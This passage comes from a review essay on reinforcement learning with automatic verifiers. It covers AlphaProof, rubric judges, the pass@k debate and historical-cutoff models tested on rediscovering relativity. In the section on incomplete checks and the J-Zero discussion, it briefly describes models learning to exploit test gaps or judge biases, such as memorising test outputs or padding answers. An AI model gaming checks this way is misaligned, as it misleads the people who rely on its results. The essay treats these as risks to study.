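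Pu and colleagues then let some of the faulty programs through while using the agreement reward. When they admitted 5% of these programs, test accuracy barely changed, even though agreement in training had already begun to diverge from correctness. A stable test score therefore doesn't show that the training signal is reliable. Accuracy was still 65% when they admitted 20%, but only 0.4% when they admitted 40%.

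Even with the strict filter, the model's progress slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposed programs were entering the training set, and most of the rest were no longer at a useful level of difficulty. In Schaul's terms, the loop still had good feedback but no longer had enough coverage.

### AlphaProof: learning from proofs that Lean accepts

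*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. AlphaProof builds a proof in Lean one step at a time. A three-billion-parameter network suggests steps and estimates how many remain, and a search explores the most promising steps. The system loses one point for each step, so shorter proofs score higher. The training data excludes failed attempts, and Lean checks every proof it includes.

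AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems because mathematics, unlike chess, has no single starting position. A language model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any statement it received. The network had also been trained on human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Much of the range of mathematics in its training therefore came from people, while Lean provided feedback on the proofs.

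The main training run took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one chip running for one day). By the end, the system could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search, so training did more than speed up the search.

When AlphaProof still couldn't solve a problem, it trained further on that problem. A language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of the network practised on these variants and the original until it found a proof or ran out of time. It received no reward for a false proof. Zuo and colleagues also trained a model on the questions it was trying to answer, but they rewarded agreement with the majority, which could be wrong.

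| Average computing per problem | Method | Past Olympiad problems solved | Undergraduate competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The largest budget is 1,000 times that of the longer search, so these figures do not show how much the variants helped compared with a search with the same budget.

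At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after two to three days of training on each. One was the hardest of the year, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve either combinatorics problem. A separate system solved the geometry problem, giving a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what a mathematician intended. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translation system got 60% right on its first attempt. At the competition itself, experts translated the problems by hand. Hubert and colleagues also point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians invent new ones. Checking proofs does not show whether a new definition is worth having.

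### When checks are slow, incomplete or missing

Lean and Python are unusually good for checking answers because they are fast and cost little to run. If a system had to check 80 million statements at one second each, 1,000 computers would finish in about 22 hours. If each check were a laboratory experiment lasting one day, 1,000 laboratories would need about 219 years. A system can reduce the number of experiments by choosing them well, but Zenil and colleagues note that designing the test is often part of the scientific problem. Researchers studying an unfamiliar process may have to decide what to measure, build the instruments and work out which patterns come from the instruments.

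A fast check can also be incomplete. If a test suite covers ten inputs, a program that has stored the ten right outputs will pass. This is why Absolute Zero keeps some examples hidden. Training can teach a model to exploit such gaps, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, even if the designers didn't mean to reward it.

The loop in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses software that solves optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest production schedule for a factory. A model with eight billion parameters, trained in this loop without expert-labelled data, outperformed much larger general-purpose models, including one with 744 billion parameters, across six benchmarks. The software can find the best schedule for a given set of equations, but it cannot check whether the equations describe the factory.

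For essays, advice and other open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model scores one by one. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than using either alone. *QUBRIC* (2026) finds that vague questions lead to vague criteria and uninformative rewards, so its method first rewrites the questions as specific scenarios.

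Researchers disagree about how accurate such judges need to be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but warns that training with rubrics depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Pu and colleagues cite research in which training on a fixed set of problems kept most of its benefit even when up to 15% of the labels were wrong. They argue that self-play is more fragile, because a bad exercise also influences the exercises the model writes next. As with majority votes, the kind of error probably matters at least as much as the error rate.

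Another approach keeps the model fixed and improves its instructions. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on law-firm tasks whose answers are hard to check automatically. The system studied the firm's documents, attempted training tasks, diagnosed its failures and rewrote its own instructions. It kept only changes that fixed failures without breaking tasks that had worked before. The pass rate on new tasks rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. No human expert or stronger model guided the revisions, but the system did receive feedback on its answers to the training tasks.

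### Can the judge improve too?

Once all of a model's answers satisfy a fixed judge, the model has nothing more to learn from that judge, even if a better judge could still tell the answers apart. Zenil and colleagues consider this the difficult case for broad self-improvement, because a system that keeps entering new subjects will need new standards. If the system writes those standards itself, it may mistake agreement with itself for success.

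*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge alongside the model. As in R-Zero, a Challenger writes tasks for a Solver, but a Judge scores the answers. To avoid training the Judge on its own opinions, J-Zero uses pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. It ranks the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, since only the Solver is trained to answer well. It also splits some tasks into parts, has the Solver answer each part, and ranks the assembled answer above the Solver's single attempt at the whole task.

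This method beat earlier self-play methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. It was still improving after ten rounds, while the earlier methods began to decline after two. A version with a frozen Judge did worse, which suggests that much of the gain came from updating the Judge.

The Judge started as an existing model built to predict which answers people prefer. Unlike Lean's verdicts, the rankings are assumptions that hold on average. If an assembled answer is sometimes longer than the single attempt but no better, the Judge could learn to reward length, and the Solver would then learn to write longer answers.

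## Does reinforcement learning teach a model anything its base model could not do?

An external check can reward a right answer only after the model has produced one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might therefore only make a model reliably give answers that it used to give occasionally. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly by comparing trained models with their base models.

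### Telling new ability from better aim

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a solution with a 1% chance per attempt appears in 92% of runs of 256 attempts, while a solution with a one-in-a-million chance appears in about one run in 3,900.

Suppose training raises p, the chance of success on each attempt, from 1% to 50%. Pass@1 rises by 49 points, but pass@256 rises by only 8, because the model could already usually find a solution within 256 attempts. If training instead raises p from one in a million to 1%, pass@1 rises by only one point, but pass@256 rises from almost nothing to 92%. A gain at large k therefore suggests that the model can now solve problems that were out of reach in practice. If the gain appears only at small k, training has more likely made the model more reliable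 on problems it could already solve.

The two curves can also cross. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, while a trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. The trained model scores 60% however many attempts it gets. The base model averages 5% with one attempt, just over 60% with 18, and solves practically all the problems with 256.

To reduce noise, researchers usually collect n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers includes a correct one:

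$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The starting models for programming and images had already had some fine-tuning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

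The researchers also trained a seven-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of programming problems, both models solved the same 19, the trained model solved one that the base model didn't, and the base model solved four that the trained model didn't.

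Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability of a model trained with reinforcement learning is bounded by its base model's. This is more convincing because they also tested a model trained on worked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k stayed well above its base model's at both small and large k. So pass@k can reveal new ability when training supplies it.

They suggest that AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, escaped this limit because Go has few enough moves for a program to start from random play. A language model has far too many possible outputs for that, so it has to start from what it learned in pretraining, which also keeps its attempts close to what it already does.

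### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 tries and a 64% chance in 1,024. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k therefore overstates base models' reasoning ability. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, with another language model judging the reasoning. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its base model at every k up to 1,024.

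They also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The average reward is $p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$, so sound reasoning beats the average by

$$(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)$$

This is positive whenever α is greater than β, and training then makes sound reasoning more common.

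Lucky guesses probably explain some, but not all, of the base models' catching up in mathematics. Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at the hardest problems each model had solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a school-level set, and 24 of them had at least one valid solution. On AIME, the count was five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. The base models also caught up in programming, where it is hard to pass every test by luck. They may not always do so, since Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a later edition of the same programming benchmark.

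A trained model's written reasoning doesn't always produce its answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of reasoning task. They cut its reasoning short at each point and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. In 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training than before. On tasks where the reasoning ended up doing little to affect or explain the answer, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much. The reasoning's effect on the answer and how well it explained the answer both rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

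### Longer training and combined skills

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stuck to one subject and stopped before the model could explore fully. Liu's team found new reasoning patterns after training, but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Yue and colleagues found that more training lowered pass@256, but their run lasted 450 steps and used only mathematics, which is the kind of training that *ProRL* criticises.

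Another reply is that training can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that rearrange or alter a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names so that a model could not guess their effects. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row. They tested the model on functions not used in the reinforcement learning stage.

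Accuracy on three-function problems rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both near zero. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the two-function problems never got above 2.6% on three functions. Yuan and colleagues report that pass@k also rose substantially on hard problems where the starting model's pass@k was near zero, so the gains were not limited to problems it could already solve easily given enough attempts. They think earlier studies missed such gains by testing on problems the base model could mostly solve already.

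Models taught skills separately have struggled to combine them unaided. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned individual mathematical skills well but seldom solved problems that needed two together, and scored near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, although practice on the combined tasks does improve the separate skills. Rewarding combinations directly seems to work better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

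Other researchers think the ability to combine skills comes from earlier training. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand had models with up to 32 billion parameters write programs from a fixed set of 119 operations. Training on a handful of well-chosen examples taught the models to combine operations. Subsequent reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

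Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, could see more directly what training changed, because they had taught their small model its methods. The task was arithmetic with invented symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They taught versions of the model to work forwards, backwards or both ways on problems of two to five steps, and then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. Models taught only one method never invented the other, and they levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy. The model taught both, from examples that used them at random, learned which method suited which problem and exceeded 95%.

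Part of this disagreement is about what counts as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat longer chains of reasoning as an improvement to an existing strategy, while Yuan and colleagues treat them as a new skill. For recursive self-improvement, the label matters less than whether the model can now finish tasks it could not finish before. Sometimes it can do so just by becoming more reliable at individual steps. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time completes a five-step task, with no checks along the way, about once in 100,000 attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is about 0.3%. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, the model completes the task on the first attempt 59% of the time. This would appear as a new ability in a test of the whole task, but only as greater reliability in a test of single steps.

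### Why the hardest problems teach nothing

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace the limit that Yue and colleagues found to the way the training algorithm compares answers. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, the model answers each question G times and each answer earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage:

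$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The question's contribution to training is

$$\hat A_1 g_1 + \hat A_2 g_2 + \dots + \hat A_G g_G$$

where $g_i$ is the change in the parameters that would make answer i more likely. Answers with a positive advantage therefore become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

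If every answer is wrong, every $r_i$ and their average are 0, so every advantage and the whole sum are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when every answer is right. If m of the G answers are right and ε is negligible, each right answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{m/(G-m)}$. A single success among eight attempts therefore gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with −0.38 for each failure, so a rare success has a strong effect.

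The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

The chance that a group of eight attempts includes both correct and incorrect answers is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 7.7% for one it solves 1% of the time, and about 1 in 125,000 for one it solves once in a million attempts. Training therefore gets almost no direct signal from the problems that would most expand what the model can do.

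Practice on easier problems can still make such problems solvable, because training on any question changes the same parameters. The chance of solving a harder problem can rise until its groups of attempts start to include successes. This may be why practice on two functions helped Yuan's model with three.

### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai and colleagues designed a training method to get around the zero-advantage problem. In each of three rounds, a model attempted every training problem up to 256 times. The researchers picked 20 to 43 problems near the limit of its ability, including some it had never solved. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to these problems. The original model trained on the solutions, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems.

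They tried this on five models with seven or eight billion parameters and tested the results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The new training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, 538 test problems went unsolved in 256 attempts before the new training, and 350 did afterward. The models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed on 38 they had solved before. Some changes in both directions are probably luck, since failing all 256 attempts shows only that the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 1.2%.

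The models did not achieve this gain on their own, because the teacher supplied solutions they could not find. Each model received only 60 to 103 of these solutions over the three rounds, but they were for the problems where its own attempts taught it least. Cai and colleagues did not report results for models trained only on the worked solutions, so their experiment can't separate the teacher's contribution from that of reinforcement learning.

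Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, although Wen and colleagues had considered the same model good enough to judge mathematical reasoning. A tight limit on answer length could produce such scores. In that case, part of the gain might come from learning to finish within the limit.

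The curriculum did not always beat standard training either. On AIME 2025, standard training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 12.2% to 36.7% at 256 attempts, compared with 33.3% for the curriculum.

### Borrowing one token in 25

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues asked in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* which of a trained model's choices account for its higher score. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

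The researchers then tried to get the same improvement from the base model without training it. They first tried sharpening, which samples answers in proportion to the fourth power of the probability the base model gives them. On the easier MATH-500 problems, this recovered 18% of the gain from training. On AIME, it brought no consistent improvement and did not meaningfully beat choosing the most likely token at each step.

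Next they ran both models side by side. They used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. This took the trained model's token at only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

Every one of these answers began with "Alright", as the trained model's answers usually did. Making the base model start with that word, and changing nothing else, recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points of accuracy. Most of them changed ordinary wording, and a few introduced a pause to check something, often with the word "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the base model much worse, so the benefit depended on where the trained model placed the pauses. Four per cent of the tokens is still about 250 in an average answer, and each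 of them influences everything after it.

| Share of AIME problems solved in | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 attempts | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 attempts | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 attempts | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

These results count against the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, if sharpening means making the base model's most likely answers more common. On hard problems, favouring the most likely answers did not help, and using the base model's most likely token at the disputed positions helped much less than using the trained model's. The test is not conclusive, because the sampling method handled long answers badly. It raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and a better method might recover more.

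The claim may instead be that training makes right answers more frequent when the base model could already find them in a few hundred attempts. The experiment somewhat supports this version, since the base model had caught up by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. An external reward can produce this effect without favouring the base model's preferred answers, because it reinforces whichever answers are right.

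The combined system's lead at 256 attempts is harder to interpret. Its advantage over the trained model is statistically significant, but its advantage over the base model narrowly misses significance. It also gave more varied answers than the trained model. The trained model may therefore have learned choices that help with more problems than its score over many attempts shows, while losing some of the variety needed to use them. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown that this loss of variety is the cause, or that training creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

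### Small models and short training

Wen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is expensive, so most published studies use open models with no more than 32 billion parameters. Many of the training runs discussed here lasted only a few hundred steps. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. They suggest that better exploration, or training in which a model acts and gets feedback over many turns, might do so.

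The same test is difficult to run on the leading commercial systems. Their developers seldom release the base models, so outsiders cannot make the comparison. If a system nearly always solves a benchmark at the first attempt, increasing k can barely raise its score. On a research problem that takes many hours of work, 256 attempts by each model would be expensive, and a base model that failed all of them might still succeed within 10,000.

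AlphaProof, which trained on a much larger scale than the small models, supports the opposite conclusion, because extra search did not let its earlier versions catch up with the final one. But AlphaProof also differs from the small models in many other ways, including how it searches and how many practice problems it had, so scale may not be the reason.

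## Can a model find a discovery that was kept out of its training data?

Most experiments on reinforcement learning use problems whose answers people already know, so they don't show whether a model can form a new concept. Researchers could test this by leaving a historical discovery out of a model's training data and seeing whether the model makes the discovery itself. The usual example is relativity, because Albert Einstein seems to have needed a new idea more than new data.

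### The case against rediscovering relativity

Misra thinks a model trained on physics from before 1915 could not derive relativity even with unlimited computing power, because rejecting absolute time and proposing spacetime would take a new conceptual structure. Misra also said on the podcast The a16z Show that a model that did derive relativity this way would amount to artificial general intelligence.

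The date in this example is wrong for its point. Einstein gave up absolute time in 1905, and the mathematician Hermann Minkowski combined space and time into spacetime in 1908. A model that had read all the physics written before 1915 would have read about both. General relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime, came later, in November 1915.

Misra's reasoning starts from measurements showing that transformers, the networks behind language models, come very close to Bayesian inference in controlled tests. According to *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, Misra concludes that current models "navigate" a known space of possibilities and cannot create a new one. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis H a prior probability and revises it in the light of evidence E:

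$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

If a hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. But a language model gives some probability to every text, including a statement of relativity in the vocabulary of 1904. Even a hypothesis with a prior of one in a billion reaches about even odds after 30 independent observations, if each is twice as likely under that hypothesis as under its rival. So a Bayesian learner misses a new theory only if it never considers the theory or has too little evidence for it.

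### Zahavy's missing step

In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein had almost no evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. The theory was extremely accurate. Experiments had shown that a body's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals its gravitational mass to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had very little error to learn from.

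In 1907, Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof. That person would feel no gravity, so he proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy classifies this step as abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Peirce. If you know that rain wets the street and that it is raining, you can deduce that the street is wet. If you have seen many wet streets after rain, you can induce the rule. If you see a wet street and guess that it rained, you are using abduction, and your guess may be wrong. Zahavy extends the term to inventing a new rule, and thinks language models are "structurally incapable" of this because they cannot simulate physical experience as Einstein did.

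Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. He adds that it might also detect the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in the equations of electromagnetism, much as it detects a bug in a program. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption, which took two years to correct. Zahavy thinks current systems could in theory find that kind of mistake.

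The claim about abduction is also narrow. Zahavy says that the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a benchmark where a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap. Models solve many of these puzzles, but Zahavy thinks they can't come up with the revealing situation in the first place, such as the falling observer.

A pattern-finder may also have had something to work with. Newton's theory gives every body two masses that always turn out to be equal, and never explains why. A learner that prefers short descriptions has a reason to look for a theory with only one. Zahavy replies that this simplicity is visible only afterwards, because Einstein worked through more complicated mathematics to reach general relativity, and a program seeking short descriptions might have settled for the hypothetical planet Vulcan. This is a reasonable worry about search, but it doesn't show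 that a model can't find the theory. Zahavy argues from history, and the paper includes no experiments on models.

### Does a new idea need physical experience?

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that abduction needs simulated sensation. In August, Balani and Panda (2026) offered Max Planck as a counterexample in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. Planck proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed units, E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. He did not need to imagine a falling body. Balani and Panda describe his proposal as a response to the older physics' absurd prediction that a hot object should emit infinite energy.

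Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements of the radiation, then introduced the units of energy to explain why it worked. Pattern-finding therefore contributed more to the discovery than Balani and Panda allow, though the example still counts against the claim that a body is necessary.

Their own explanation is that a thinker abandons a rule only when being wrong has physical consequences for the thinker, and that a language model with fixed parameters faces none. They cite results in which accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems got harder, while the randomness of the models' output hardly changed. If models don't detect when they are doing badly, they are handicapped in doing research. But Planck would not obviously have faced physical consequences for a wrong theory of radiation, and training does penalise a model for its errors.

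Balani and Panda summarise two other replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. The equations can therefore be reached without starting from the equivalence principle, but quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, so a model limited to earlier text could not have used Feynman's route. Farmer argues that some new ideas come from recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which a person can do on paper. The equivalence principle may be one such idea.

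Particle physics has more examples. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines eight episodes in which physicists added a concept to the theory of fundamental particles, and says four of them began with a mathematical requirement rather than a measurement. For instance, physicists proposed the charm quark so that certain processes would cancel out in their equations, and experiments later found it.

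If some new concepts are repairs to an inconsistent theory, a model that can detect the inconsistency could search for a repair. Zahavy doubts that it would choose the right one. Whether it could do so in practice depends on how many candidate repairs there are and how soon anyone can tell a good one from a bad one. Experiments could help to answer this.

### Choosing what to hide

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present this in *Introducing talkie* as a question that their own kind of model might one day answer. This test would not settle the argument with Zahavy, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle by 1911, and Zahavy thinks models can do the part that remained. A test of the jump to that principle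 would need training text that stops before late 1907.

To test whether a model could discover special relativity, its training text would have to stop before the middle of 1905. That text would still include the equations Hendrik Lorentz had published for moving objects, so the model would need to reinterpret them rather than invent them.

In the Einstein test, a fuller proposal from 2026, experts choose a breakthrough and give an AI system only what people knew beforehand. The system can ask for experiments, and the experts supply the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. The system passes if its theory is equivalent to or better than the historical one. It has to decide when it has finished, so nobody can pick the one good answer out of thousands of guesses.

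In any such test, the prompt can reveal some or all of the discovery. Asking a model whether gravity and acceleration might be the same would give it away. Even a neutral question about gravity shows the model which problem to work on, whereas physicists in 1907 had many to choose from and few thought gravity was one of them. A prompt that picks out one of 1,000 equally promising problems provides about 10 bits of information.

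### Models that have read only old books

A historical-cutoff model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Michael Hla has built several, the original of which, GPT-1900, was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. *GPT-1905* describes a later version with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on about 40 billion tokens from digitised books and newspapers. Its training data covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity.

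Hla then trained versions of GPT-1900 further on physics texts and used reinforcement learning to make them reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model is given evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and has to explain why the older physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better. But explaining why an old theory fails is only part of finding a new one, and the trainer had already chosen the experiments that turned out to matter. If the grader draws on modern physics, each reward may also push the model a little towards it.

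Levine and colleagues trained a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Relativity and quantum mechanics were well known by then, so Talkie could only be tested on later discoveries. The researchers suggest testing it on Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and the patents for the helicopter and the photocopier, but they had not yet reported such a test.

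Researchers tested whether models like Talkie could learn to program. They showed the models a few examples in Python, a language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though they slowly improved with scale. Every correct program was a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It had apparently grasped the idea of an inverse, but the researchers had supplied the new concept in the prompt.

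In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) show how weak these models are. They built a similar model called TypewriterLM and tested several models on multiple-choice science questions from school exams, where guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
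| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions probably require knowledge from after 1900, so the comparison is a little unfair to the older models. Still, GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder questions. If it can't answer school science questions, its failure to invent relativity is not evidence about whether a stronger model could.

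More parameters alone won't fix this, because old text is scarce and badly transcribed. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Luo and colleagues' collection of 54 billion tokens is more than 99% books and only 0.13% Royal Society papers. Both collections are mainly English, but Einstein and Planck published mostly in German.

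The other difficulty is that later knowledge can leak into the training. Luo and colleagues list library stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses among the modern material that gets into scanned books. A later editor's footnote can contain the discovery itself. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. When Levine and colleagues tried newer AI transcription software, it inserted modern facts into the old text. They also used Anthropic's Claude to judge Talkie's answers when training it for conversation, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour.

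If a model succeeds, a single page about the discovery that was overlooked when filtering the training data could explain the result. A few such leaks don't weaken the evidence from a failure, since the model failed despite them. A larger model is more likely to succeed, but it is also better at remembering a page it saw once.

### Disguised discoveries and invented rules

The strongest models were trained on text about relativity, so another approach is to test them on problems where recalling that text doesn't help. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gave a 20-billion-parameter model five cases, each with two competing explanations, and asked which explanation reinterpreted the existing theory. Three cases were historical, and the researchers invented the other two. In a disguised version of the test, they replaced every identifying name but kept the statistics on how well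 each explanation fitted the data.

| Case | Named | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that on these cases the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations. The model still did well on the disguised relativity case, apparently because the formula $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

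The invented cases make that conclusion less secure. The model had no history to remember in those cases, yet its accuracy fell by 58 points, more than in any historical case. Meaningful names may help a model to reason, as they help people. With 24 trials, a score of 25% is also lower than guessing would usually produce, so the disguised wording may have led the model to the wrong answer. The paper doesn't generalise beyond these five cases and notes that changing names also affects accuracy in school arithmetic. The model also only had to choose between two explanations, which is much easier than thinking of one.

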